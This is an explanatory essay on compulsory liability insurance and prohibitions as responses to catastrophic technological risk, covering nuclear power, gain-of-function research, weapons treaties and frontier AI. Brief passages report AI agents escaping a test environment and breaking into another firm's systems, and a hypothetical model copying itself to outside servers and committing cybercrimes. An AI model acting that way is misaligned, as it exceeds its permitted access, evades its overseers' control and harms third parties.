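# Insurance Requirements and Bans on Dangerous Technologies as Responses to Catastrophic Risk

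## Catastrophic harm, liability, insurance and prohibition: the basic ideas

A government can respond to catastrophic risk from a dangerous technology by requiring insurance or by prohibiting the technology. An insurance requirement allows a firm to operate only if it holds liability cover of a specified kind and size. A prohibition, or ban, forbids anyone to develop, hold or use the technology. Catastrophic harm here means harm that exceeds what the responsible firm could pay, up to and including human extinction. The developer is the firm or laboratory that creates the technology.

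Most of the evidence comes from four technologies. A severe accident at a nuclear power plant can spread radioactive material over a wide area, and residents' losses may be many times what the operator is worth. A virus that a laboratory has altered to spread more easily or cause worse disease could escape and start a pandemic. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order on such research, lists "widespread mortality" among the research's possible effects. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are designed to kill on a large scale, and their developers are mostly states. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day, might help terrorists build a biological weapon, the example legal scholar Gabriel Weil uses in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

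People disagree about how far the danger from AI extends. The law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped the closed environment in which the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay against putting a number on the probability of an AI apocalypse, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but grants that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. The question of who pays for such damage therefore arises either way.

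At present, the losses from a disaster would fall mostly on people who have no share in the developer's business and no say in how it operates, while the developer collects the revenue from its technology. Economists call this an external cost, or negative externality, and their standard remedy is to charge it to whoever causes it, so that the firm weighs it as it weighs wages or rent. A tax can do this where the damage is easy to measure in advance. Weil gives the example of carbon dioxide: the contribution of one ton to climate change is fairly well known, but nobody could trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. He thinks the reverse is true of AI. Nobody can say how much danger one training run adds, so a tax would have no sound basis, but harm that has already happened should often be traceable to a particular system and its developer, which favours charging the developer afterwards.

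### Liability

Liability is such a charge. A court orders the party that caused an accident to pay damages equal to the victim's loss, which gives firms a reason to prevent the loss. Two rules govern when a firm must pay. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays whether or not it was careless. Negligence is the dominant rule, according to *Liability for Accidents* by Steven Shavell (2008), a professor of law and economics at Harvard, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. Courts generally also require the activity to be uncommon, a condition that Shavell criticises in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). This condition could keep a widely used technology such as AI under the negligence rule, however dangerous it turned out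 to be.

In the basic model, a firm spends x on care, and an accident that would cause harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm. Proper care is the level of spending that minimizes this sum. Under strict liability the firm pays both parts, so proper care is also its own cheapest choice. Under negligence, if the court requires proper care and no more, a firm that spends less is liable for all of h when an accident happens and gains nothing by spending more, so it also chooses proper care.

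So far the two rules have the same effect, but they differ in how they affect the activity level, which is how much of something a firm does rather than how carefully it does it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, first set out the comparison. Suppose that proper care costs $10 for each unit of the activity and still leaves an expected harm of $5. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing for that harm, so it carries out every unit worth more than $10. Under strict liability, it must also pay for the harm, so it gives up the units worth between $10 and $15, which cost society more than they bring in. The excess activity under negligence matters more when the expected harm remaining after proper care is larger. It could matter a great deal for a technology that has a small chance of causing enormous loss even when used carefully.

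Courts also need to know less under strict liability. They have to establish only the harm and who caused it, whereas in a negligence case they must also work out what proper care would have been and what the firm did. Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that if courts cannot observe or assess a precaution, such as research and development, the negligence standard will not include it and the firm has no legal reason to take it. Weil applies this point to AI. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliable, and a rule that requires only established safety practices gives developers little reason to look for better ones.

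(The model assumes that only the injurer can reduce the risk. That fits a town downwind of a reactor rather better than it fits a company with poorly secured servers. Where victims can protect themselves, courts usually pair strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim bears the loss.)

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose argument for a smaller role for tort law prompted Weil's essay, worry that strict liability might stifle useful work. The worry has a respectable economic basis, since a firm that pays for all the harm its technology does but earns only part of the benefit will do too little useful work. Weil answers that governments should then pay for the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of excusing firms from liability. This is right in principle, because excusing firms rewards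 reckless developers along with useful ones. But it depends on governments paying for the right things, and Weil accepts that one can dispute how well existing subsidies do so.

Liability is an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell cites estimates that each dollar a victim receives costs a dollar or more in lawyers, courts and the parties' time, and ordinary accident insurance delivers the same money for much less. He concludes that the case for liability must rest largely on the incentives it creates. It therefore matters what happens to those incentives when a firm passes its liability on to an insurer.

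### Insurance

An insurance policy exchanges an uncertain loss for a fixed payment, the premium. *Risk and Insurance* (Anderson and Brown 2005), a study note for trainee actuaries, uses the example of a car owner. In any year the owner has an 80 percent chance of no accident, a 10 percent chance of repairs costing 500, an 8 percent chance of repairs costing 5,000 and a 2 percent chance of losing the car, worth 15,000. The expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability (50 + 400 + 300), or 750 a year. In most years the owner loses nothing, but in a few the loss is much larger than 750. The standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes typically fall from the average, is 2,442, over three times the expected loss.

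If 100 such owners pool their risk, the expected loss rises a hundredfold, to 75,000, but the standard deviation rises only tenfold, to 24,418, because one owner's bad year tends to be offset by other owners' good ones. The standard deviation falls from 326 percent of the expected loss to about 33 percent, and this percentage keeps falling in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of owners. A large insurer can therefore forecast its total claims quite closely without knowing who will crash. It charges each owner the expected 750 plus a margin for expenses and unexpected losses. With a margin of 30 percent, the premium is 975.

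This depends on the accidents being independent. If the 100 owners always had their accidents in the same years, the standard deviation for the pool would be 244,182, and pooling would achieve nothing. Anderson and Brown give the example of an insurer asked to cover every shop in one district against fire, where a single blaze could spread to them all.

Policies rarely pay for everything. A deductible is the first slice of each loss, which the policyholder bears. A policy limit is the most that the insurer will pay. For the 100 car owners, Anderson and Brown calculate the effect of each:

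| Policy | Expected claims per owner | Expected claims, 100 owners | Standard deviation, 100 owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | 750 | 75,000 | 24,418 |
| Deductible of 500 | 650 | 65,000 | 23,243 |
| Deductible of 500 and limit of 12,500 | 610 | 61,000 | 20,911 |

The deductible spares the insurer the cost of handling small claims and leaves the owner with a reason to avoid accidents. The limit keeps claims within what the insurer can afford. The policyholder bears any loss above it, so the owner of the wrecked 15,000 car receives 12,500 and pays the rest. The limit matters little for an ordinary driver, because losses above 1 million are so rare that doubling liability cover from 1 million to 2 million adds very little to the premium. It matters much more for a technology whose rare disasters account for most of the expected harm, because it may exclude most of the cost that the premium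 ought to reflect.

Insurers also buy insurance, which is called reinsurance. The insurer passes all or part of the risk in its policies to another company, the reinsurer, which may pass some of it on again. *Reinsurance*, a page by the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, lists protection against catastrophes and greater capacity to write policies among the usual reasons for buying it. Reinsurance can spread a loss in one country among investors in several others, so the industry can absorb larger losses, though there is still a limit.

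Liability insurance works in the same way, except that it covers damages the policyholder owes to somebody else. Many places require drivers to have it. If the insurer can see how careful a firm is, it can set the premium at p(x)h. The firm then pays for its risk in advance instead of paying damages after the harm, and a careful firm pays less. If the insurer cannot see how careful the firm is, the firm has less reason to be careful, because someone else now pays for the harm (economists call this moral hazard). Shavell notes that fear of moral hazard held back the sale of liability insurance for decades in many countries, and that the Soviet Union did not allow it at all. Taking out a policy does not by itself make accidents rarer or smaller. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines whether insurers can make their customers safer in the case of AI, despite moral hazard.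 Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, calls the question "much debated".

### Prohibition

A ban sets the activity level at zero, whereas liability and insurance put a price on the activity and let the firm decide whether it is worth the money. In Shavell's model, a ban is the right policy when even the first unit of the activity brings less benefit than the cost of care plus the expected harm. The United States Government (2026) makes this kind of judgement in its policy for stopping high-risk life sciences research. It holds that the risks of some experiments clearly outweigh their benefits and that nobody should perform them "in any circumstance". In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease specialists dispute where the line falls and say that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared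 for outbreaks. Because a ban gives up whatever good the activity would have done, somebody has to estimate that good beforehand.

Bans differ in what they forbid. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons, so a state could comply and still stockpile them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, covers much more. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office, members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons. They must also take national measures to prevent these activities on their own territory, which is how a treaty between states comes to bind a laboratory or a firm. A ban on use alone does little to prevent accidents, because it leaves stocks that can leak or go missing. A ban on possession removes the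 stocks but not the knowledge of how to make the weapons, and only a ban on development tries to prevent people from gaining that knowledge in the first place.

Some prohibitions are weaker than an outright ban. The American policy of 2026 prohibits federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which is roughly work that could make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, with serious consequences for society. A scientist who breaks the rule can lose federal support for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. A funding ban does not in itself outlaw the same experiment if it is privately funded.

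A moratorium is a ban with an end date or a stated condition for lifting it. The executive order of May 2025 led to one by directing agencies to suspend federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had completed a new policy, as the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* explains. The new policy arrived fourteen months later and made the funding ban permanent. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would far outperform every human at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the work. That is also a moratorium, although it will be hard to distinguish from a permanent ban if the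 conditions are never met. A permanent ban can also let its members leave. The Biological Weapons Convention has unlimited duration, but any member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

### Firms that cannot pay and losses that nobody will cover

Two problems recur in this subject. The first is that a firm may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award, so it has too little reason to be careful and too much reason to expand. Shavell considers this a problem of substantial importance because firms often cause harm that far exceeds their assets. One response is to require insurance, but the second problem is that some risks are uninsurable, either because private insurers will not cover them at any price a buyer would pay or because no payment could make up for the loss.

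Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, acknowledged this second difficulty in its stock-market prospectus, warning investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, most AI accidents would fall short of catastrophe and many of those could potentially be insured, but civilisation-scale harm would make insurance largely irrelevant. A ban does not depend on the developer's wealth or an insurer's willingness to sell a policy, but the government must be able to find out who is breaking it.

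## How an insurance requirement changes a developer's incentives

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a judgment-proof electric utility deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility has only $100 million in assets, so that is the most it can lose. It may therefore build the plant even when the danger outweighs the benefit, and then spend too little on running it safely.

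In the basic model of liability, a firm minimizes x + p(x)h, its spending on care plus the expected harm. Now suppose that the firm's assets, y, are smaller than the harm, h. A court can award h, but the victims can collect only y, so the firm minimizes

x + p(x) · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is whichever of the two amounts is smaller. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the problem this way. (The 1986 paper works with the utility of wealth instead of money, so that it can also deal with firms that dislike risk.) An extra dollar of care still reduces the chance of the full harm, but the firm counts only the reduction in its own expected loss, and so it stops spending too early. The fewer assets it has, the less care it takes. It also runs the activity in cases where it should not, because it sets its gains against p(x)y when the true expected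 harm is p(x)h.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion. Each year its technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $40 million a year would cut that chance to 1 in 2,000. The precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, more than twelve times its cost. But the developer can lose at most its $10 billion, so halving the chance of that loss is worth only $5 million a year to it. It therefore declines the precaution, even if its managers understand the danger.

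An insurance requirement makes the developer pay for some of the harm it was ignoring. Suppose the government requires $100 billion of cover, and the insurer knows whether the developer takes the precaution and charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. The premium is $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. That saving alone exceeds the precaution's $40 million cost, so the developer now takes it. With only $2 billion of cover, the precaution would reduce the premium by $1 million. Including the $5 million benefit from protecting its own assets, the developer would gain $6 million, and it would still decline to take the precaution.

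| Required cover | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Developer's total saving | Takes the precaution? | Developer's yearly cost of care and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | $5m | No | $10m |
| $2bn | $2m | $1m | $6m | No | $12m |
| $100bn | $100m | $50m | $55m | Yes | $95m |
| $1,000bn | $1,000m | $500m | $500m | Yes | $540m |

(These figures leave out the insurer's expenses, and the small amount by which paying for premiums and care reduces the assets that the developer could lose.)

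An insurance requirement changes the developer's precautions only if it reaches about $70 billion of cover. A lower requirement would still provide more money to the victims of a disaster.

Correcting a developer's activity level takes more cover than correcting its level of care. Even with the precaution, the technology costs society $540 million a year, but a developer with $100 billion of cover pays only $95 million. If the technology were worth $200 million a year, the developer would take the precaution and keep operating, even though society would be better off if it stopped. Making it stop would require about $310 billion of cover.

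Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes proper care avoids liability altogether under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. If a court would treat a developer without the precaution as negligent, taking the precaution would save the developer the whole $10 million a year that it otherwise expects to lose, which is still too little to justify the precaution. But a developer with assets of $40 billion would now take it, compared with the $80 billion needed under strict liability. Negligence loses this advantage if the court does not know about the precaution.

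### Why a firm does not buy enough cover by choice

A government must require insurance to get these effects, because a judgment-proof firm that bought it voluntarily would be paying to protect other people. Shavell considers a person with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. If that person buys full cover, 70% of the premium pays for liability that they would never have had to pay themselves. A firm that cares only about its average outcome will therefore buy no cover, and a firm that dislikes risk will buy it only if its assets are large enough to be worth protecting. The developer in the example has even less reason to insure. Cover of $100 billion would cost it $100 million a year and would not save it from bankruptcy, because the harm is ten times larger than the policy.

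A government could instead require the developer to hold a minimum level of assets. This keeps the firm's own money at stake, but it excludes firms that could easily afford the expected loss from the risk they create. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage, with an expected loss of $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who have less than that but would willingly pay the $100,000. If the potential harm were $1,000 billion, requiring assets equal to the harm would exclude nearly every firm in the world, which would amount to a ban.

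Under direct safety regulation, a regulator that knew about the precaution could instead order the developer to take it. But the developer would still pay nothing for the remaining danger, so it would still have too much reason to expand.

### Moral hazard

If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer takes the precaution, the premium is the same either way, and the precaution no longer saves the developer $50 million. Shavell shows that a requirement to buy full cover leads firms to take the efficient level of care if insurers can observe care, and to take no care if insurers cannot, because firms then have nothing of their own at stake and no discount to earn.

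In another version of his example, the utility has a net worth of $200 million and is legally required to hold a $1 billion insurance policy, roughly the harm that a serious accident would cause. The utility might decide against more frequent safety inspections or better worker training if neither would lower its premium. Without the requirement, it might have bought little or no insurance. Its own $200 million would then have been at risk, so it might have paid for the inspections.

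The requirement still does some good in such a case. The insurer has to charge enough to cover its average claims, so the utility pays for the expected harm even though being careful would not lower its premium. It will build the plant only if the plant is worth building with the premium included. A requirement can therefore limit how much of a risky activity takes place even while it weakens the incentive to be careful.

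Shavell distinguishes two ways in which insurance makes people less careful. The first is ordinary moral hazard. A person with $200,000 in assets who might owe $100,000, and who buys $80,000 of cover, has only $20,000 left to lose. If the same person might owe $1 million, $500,000 of cover doesn't have this effect, because an accident would take everything he has with or without it. But paying a $30,000 premium leaves him with $170,000 to lose instead of $200,000, which slightly reduces his reason to be careful.

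Catastrophic harm belongs mostly to the second kind. Suppose that the developer with $10 billion buys $100 billion of cover from an insurer that cannot observe whether it takes the precaution, so the premium is $100 million either way. The developer now has $9.9 billion to lose, and halving the risk is worth $4.95 million a year to it instead of $5 million, so it still declines the precaution. The requirement has provided $100 billion to compensate victims but has had almost no effect on the probability of a catastrophe.

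The greater damage is to the developer's incentive to prevent smaller accidents, which it could have paid for without insurance. Suppose a different precaution, also costing $40 million a year, would cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. An uninsured developer would take it because it reduces expected losses by $50 million a year. But if insurance covers the whole accident and the premium does not depend on care, the developer saves nothing by taking the precaution and so will not take it. A badly designed requirement could therefore cause more ordinary accidents without preventing catastrophes.

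A very large deductible would solve much of this problem. If the policy paid only for harm above $10 billion, the developer would bear the full cost of the $5 billion accident and would have as much reason to prevent it as it had without insurance. Trout also favours a requirement that focuses on catastrophic losses and excludes routine ones.

Moral hazard at an AI developer might be hard to notice. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo, suggests that an insured laboratory could run shallower safety evaluations or confine its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to obvious attacks. It could also choose controls that are easy to display over those that reduce the hazard most, and release more autonomous models sooner. These are predictions from an economic model in which the developer earns its discount for whatever the insurer can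 see, and so puts its effort there.

Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care the insured party takes, but that either may be better when they cannot. The case for requiring insurance therefore depends heavily on how much insurers can find out and what they do with the information.

### What insurers can do to reduce risk

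Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways liability insurers influence their customers' conduct: pricing, underwriting, contract design, claims handling, loss prevention services, research and education, and dealings with public regulators. These work quite differently for rare catastrophes than for car crashes.

A premium that falls when a developer takes more care works much like a tax on danger. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) defend insurers as regulators of safety in *Outsourcing Regulation*, and in a shorter version for the Cato Institute they explain why such a price can be better than a rule. A government agency must decide whether to require a safety measure of everyone. An insurer only has to work out how much the measure reduces expected claims and offer that amount as a discount, and each customer can then decide whether the measure is worth its cost.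 For example, American car insurers often take 20 percent off the premium for a car fitted with LoJack, a transmitter that helps the police find it after a theft.

Insurers learn how risky a customer is from application forms, site surveys and shared industry data. They also adjust the premium according to the customer's past losses, which is called experience rating. Experience rating helps little with the developer in the example, because after twenty years a developer that takes the precaution has a 99 percent chance of a clean record and one that does not has a 98 percent chance. The insurer cannot tell them apart by waiting for accidents, so it must assess the precaution directly.

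An insurer that judges risk badly may charge safe and dangerous firms the same. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* describes two AI laboratories in the same price band, only one of which tests its models rigorously and releases them in stages. That laboratory pays too much, in effect subsidising its rival. Insurers would probably rely on crude categories in the first years of a requirement, when they would have little other information.

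**Conditions of cover.** A policy can require maintenance, training or a safety programme, and it can give the insurer the right to audit them. Insurers usually enforce these conditions by threatening not to pay customers who break them. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that insurers can save money by accepting most applications as true and investigating only customers who later make a claim. A customer found to have lied on the form then loses the cover.

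An insurer's threat to refuse a claim works on a homeowner, who would have to rebuild the house at his own expense. It has little effect on a developer facing $1,000 billion of harm, because the developer is bankrupt whether or not the insurer pays. If the insurer refuses, the victims lose the $100 billion that the requirement was supposed to guarantee them. For catastrophic harm, the insurer therefore has to enforce its conditions before the accident, by raising the premium or withdrawing the cover.

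Pollution insurers send engineers to examine how their customers build landfills and dispose of waste, and nuclear insurers inspect power plants. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that customers also learn from these visits. A firm may have little idea how much each of its precautions reduces the risk, whereas an insurer can compare many firms.

Shavell notes that an insurer can easily check whether a firm has installed a safety device, but will find it harder to check how people behave, including how well a utility trains its operators. This suggests that insurance will improve equipment more than judgment or discipline, even if most accidents come from lapses in judgment.

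An insurer can refuse to sell a policy. Logue (2015) observes in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* that this already gives insurers a good deal of control over ordinary life. Most people cannot buy a home without a mortgage or get a mortgage without home insurance, and most American states require drivers to carry liability insurance. If the law requires a business to be insured and every insurer refuses to cover it, the business must close, and no regulator has to prove that it was dangerous.

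However, one lax insurer is enough to keep a reckless firm in operation, and an insurer that wants to gain customers quickly may be willing to cover it. Trout collects examples from critics of regulation by insurance, who point to insurers that have underpriced risk to win market share.

**Safety research.** A firm that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while its competitors can often copy the result. An insurer that covers several of those firms gains from fewer accidents at all of them. American insurers have acted on this motive since the late nineteenth century by founding and funding laboratories and institutes, including Underwriters Laboratories and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Car insurers pay for crash tests and publish safety ratings. Trout explains that three large insurers with 80 percent of the market can organise this work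 much more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could.

Insurers sometimes lobby governments for stricter rules. The car insurance industry campaigned for compulsory airbags, and insurers developed many of the standards in American fire codes.

Insurers' interest in safety has a limit. An insurer gains when its existing customers have fewer accidents, but if there were no accidents, nobody would need insurance. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurance companies have reason to act together to keep risks high, and that they can use their lobbying power to do so. It gives the example of ransoms that insurers pay to hackers, who use the money to mount more frequent and more sophisticated attacks, which increases the demand for cyber insurance. Insurers do not necessarily plan this, but one should not assume that they want the total amount of harm to fall.

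### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude that private insurers can, and sometimes do, regulate conduct better than the government. Their argument rests on information and competition. Government officials do not earn more when there are fewer accidents, and they often inspect only a small sample of what they regulate. Courts see only the evidence the parties bring them. An insurer loses money on every claim, and it can win customers by finding precautions that reduce the premium by more than they cost. They accept that insurers' incentives sometimes diverge from society's and that "the profit motive is not a panacea".

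Ben-Shahar and Logue's strongest example is workers' compensation. American states require employers to insure against workplace injuries and to compensate injured workers regardless of fault. They report that this system reduces injuries more effectively than either negligence suits or direct government regulation, and that some direct evidence shows experience rating has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. The system is close to the combination of strict liability and compulsory insurance that Shavell recommends on the basis of his model. But a large employer has injuries every year, so its record soon reflects how careful it is, whereas the developer in the example may go for centuries without a loss.

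Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz gave the main reply in 2022. Insurers use deductibles, conditions and inspections to counter moral hazard, the tendency of insured parties to take less care. Abraham and Schwarcz think that enthusiasts have mistaken this for regulation. In their view, it only limits the extra harm that insurance itself causes, and insurance counts as regulation only if it brings harm below the level that would have occurred with no insurance at all. They see serious obstacles to that, and they regard proposals to require insurance against police misconduct, gun violence, cyberattacks and AI as over-optimistic.

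Abraham and Schwarcz are right to compare how careful firms are with insurance to how careful they would be without it. Insurers may have clever ways to reduce risk and still leave their customers less careful than they were before they bought a policy. But the result depends on how careful those customers were to begin with. A firm that could pay for all the harm it causes already has a good reason to prevent it, and an insurer will struggle to improve on that. A judgment-proof firm has much less reason to be careful. The developer with $10 billion was ignoring 99 percent of the harm, so even an insurer that can't observe its precautions well might make it more careful.

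Recent experience with home insurance supports the sceptics. Home insurers pay for storm and fire damage, so they should have a strong reason to help protect houses against it. Yet Schwarcz (2026), in *Collective Coverage*, finds that premiums often fail to reflect even the near-term risks from climate change, that discounts for strengthening a house remain limited, and that insurers regularly withdraw from the most exposed regions. He blames several features of the market, including policies that last only a year. An insurer that helps pay for a stronger roof may lose the customer at the next renewal, and a competitor will then benefit from the roof for the following thirty years.

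*The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026) adds that people who celebrate insurers as climate regulators overlook the public rules insurers work under, which help determine whether private regulation of risk is viable. A government that wants insurers to influence developers through premiums would have to let them charge dangerous developers much more.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison for AI, since it concerns software, changing threats and losses that can strike many customers at once. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on it in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). One difficulty is that insurers pay for liability, which can differ from harm. If a customer avoids blame by complying only on paper or hiding information, the insurer saves as much as if the customer had prevented the accident, and critics have documented insurers encouraging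 both. Trout is more hopeful about insurance but accepts that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders escape liability through legal manoeuvres. He thinks liability without fault would leave less room for this, because a firm could no longer escape by disputing whether it had been careless.

### When insurance might reduce harm

Trout tries to settle the dispute by asking under what conditions each side is right. He works for an AI insurer, so he has an interest in the answer, but he states that the company did not fund the research. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Centre for the Governance of AI supported it instead.

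His framework has two steps. The first is to look for reasons why firms would take the wrong amount of care without insurance. If there are none, insurers have nothing to correct, and moral hazard can only make matters worse. The second is to ask whether the insurers in that market could overcome the moral hazard that their own policies create. The result depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the market.

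Judgment-proofness is the standard explanation for why firms take too little care, but Trout finds several others. A firm racing its competitors may neglect safety research, which costs money up front and benefits everybody. A firm that expects a government rescue has less to fear from a disaster (economists call this charity hazard). Founders may be overconfident, and rare events provide little experience that could correct them. One company's accident can also damage the whole industry's reputation, but each company considers only its own share of that loss.

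The effect of an insurance requirement depends largely on who the victims are. If a product injures its buyers, they may stop buying it or demand a lower price, so the producer has a reason to make it safe even without liability. Shavell similarly concludes that insurance requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm harms only its customers. People living near a nuclear plant have no such influence, because the plant's sales don't reflect most of what they could lose. Trout therefore expects insurance to have the greatest potential against large, rare accidents that harm people who are not customers. One of his AI examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

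Trout restricts the claim to accidents. A firm cannot buy insurance against attacks it intends to carry out, and he remarks that "insurers will never replace the police".

Some evidence supports the first step. Trout reports that studies of environmental liability find strong signs that firms behave as the judgment-proof model predicts. He cites Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) on large-scale, long-term hazards and Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) on oil and gas wells in Texas. He also cites Boomhower for the more important finding that requiring insurance can improve outcomes. This supports Shavell's theory and counters the claim that compulsory insurance always makes firms careless. It is weaker support for using insurance against catastrophes, because insurers can learn from the many accidents in a state with thousands of wells.

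The framework is least certain at its second step. Trout calls his check of the empirical literature cursory, and he does not try to estimate how large a correction insurers could provide. Because catastrophes are rare, a firm can neglect the danger for years without being punished, which gives an insurer more to correct. But their rarity also deprives the insurer of the claims data it would normally use to tell a careful firm from a careless one. The insurer therefore has to rely on close inspection, and it needs enough money at risk to make inspection worth the cost. For this reason, Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned jointly by its policyholders), with only a few developers to watch.

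## Nuclear power under compulsory insurance

American nuclear power has had a specialised insurer of roughly this kind for almost seventy years. A single pool of insurance companies covers every large reactor against claims from the public, and a mutual insurer covers damage to the plants. Serious accidents are rare and could be enormously expensive, so the industry is probably the closest thing to a trial of compulsory insurance against catastrophe.

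### The bargain of 1957

The federal government owned every American reactor until 1954, when Congress opened the industry to private firms. Francis McCune, a General Electric manager, warned Congress that year that an accident could cost more than any contractor or insurer was worth. *Controlling the Atom*, the NRC's history of early nuclear regulation, describes how the government responded. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.)

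In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission gave ten insurance executives security clearances so that they could study its records. They reported that the potential catastrophe, though remote, was more serious than anything then known in industry. They also thought it essential that a committee of safety experts keep reviewing reactors, and that the government license only plants that met stringent standards.

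Insurers were willing to cover part of the risk from reactors. By May 1956 they had formed three pools that together offered $60 million to $65 million of cover for each plant. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million. But the insurers would not cover catastrophic losses above the pools' limit, and the utilities would not go ahead without such cover. Consolidated Edison said it would build its reactor but leave out the fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem.

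The Atomic Energy Commission wanted the government to pay all claims above the private insurance coverage, because it saw no sound basis for choosing a limit. Congress's atomic energy committee chose a limit of $500 million. Its staff director, James Ramey, had suggested the figure because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, accepted it because he thought an unlimited promise would alarm colleagues who worried about the budget. The Commission then told the committee that the worst accident at a plant generating 200,000 kilowatts of electricity might cause $900 million of property damage. Commonwealth Edison was planning a plant of that size, but the committee kept its limit.

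Representative Chet Holifield dissented. He took the refusal of "hardheaded insurance companies" to provide full cover as evidence that private reactors were too dangerous. He wanted the government to build reactors at isolated sites instead. A quarrel over another bill delayed the measure for a year. The Price-Anderson Act, named after Anderson and Representative Melvin Price, became law in September 1957. It limited total liability for an accident to $560 million, of which private insurers would pay $60 million and the government $500 million.

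### Who pays today

The government's share has since disappeared for large reactors. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report that consultants drafted for the NRC, Congress began in 1975 to replace federal money with a fund to which every operator would contribute after a major accident. By November 1982, when the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor, insurance and the fund together exceeded the original $560 million.

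The current figures come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last updated in 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | Operators of all 95 covered reactors | About $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
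| Surcharge | The same operators | Up to 5 percent more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Losses above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

A retrospective premium is a charge that operators pay only after an accident has used up the private insurance, so nobody holds the $15 billion in advance. The law limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, so collecting the whole amount would take nearly seven years. The industry owes nothing above the total of about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to consider further relief, but the Act does not say where the money would come from.

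The private insurance is cheap. The average premium in 2025 for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. At that price, ignoring expenses and investment income, insurers would break even if each site had a full $500 million loss about once every 455 years. Arceneaux and colleagues write that insurers rely on judgment to set premiums, because actuarial assessment is impossible with so few reactors and no significant history of losses. Insurers treat the industry as a whole and spread its risk over a long period, using premiums from quiet years to pay for future losses and later premiums to help pay for past ones.

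### Why the operator answers for everyone

The Act channels all liability for damage to the public to the reactor's operator, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must also give up most of its legal defences, which makes its liability close to strict. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), an industry group, argues that this helps victims, because one federal court can handle all the claims and victims do not have to work out which company was at fault.

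Channelling also allows insurers to offer more cover. If the designer, the builder and every supplier bought separate nuclear policies, one accident could lead to claims on dozens of them, and an insurer that had sold several would have to hold money back for each. Under the Act, insurers can put all the money they are willing to risk into a single policy for each site. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family living beside a plant cannot claim for nuclear damage on its home insurance.

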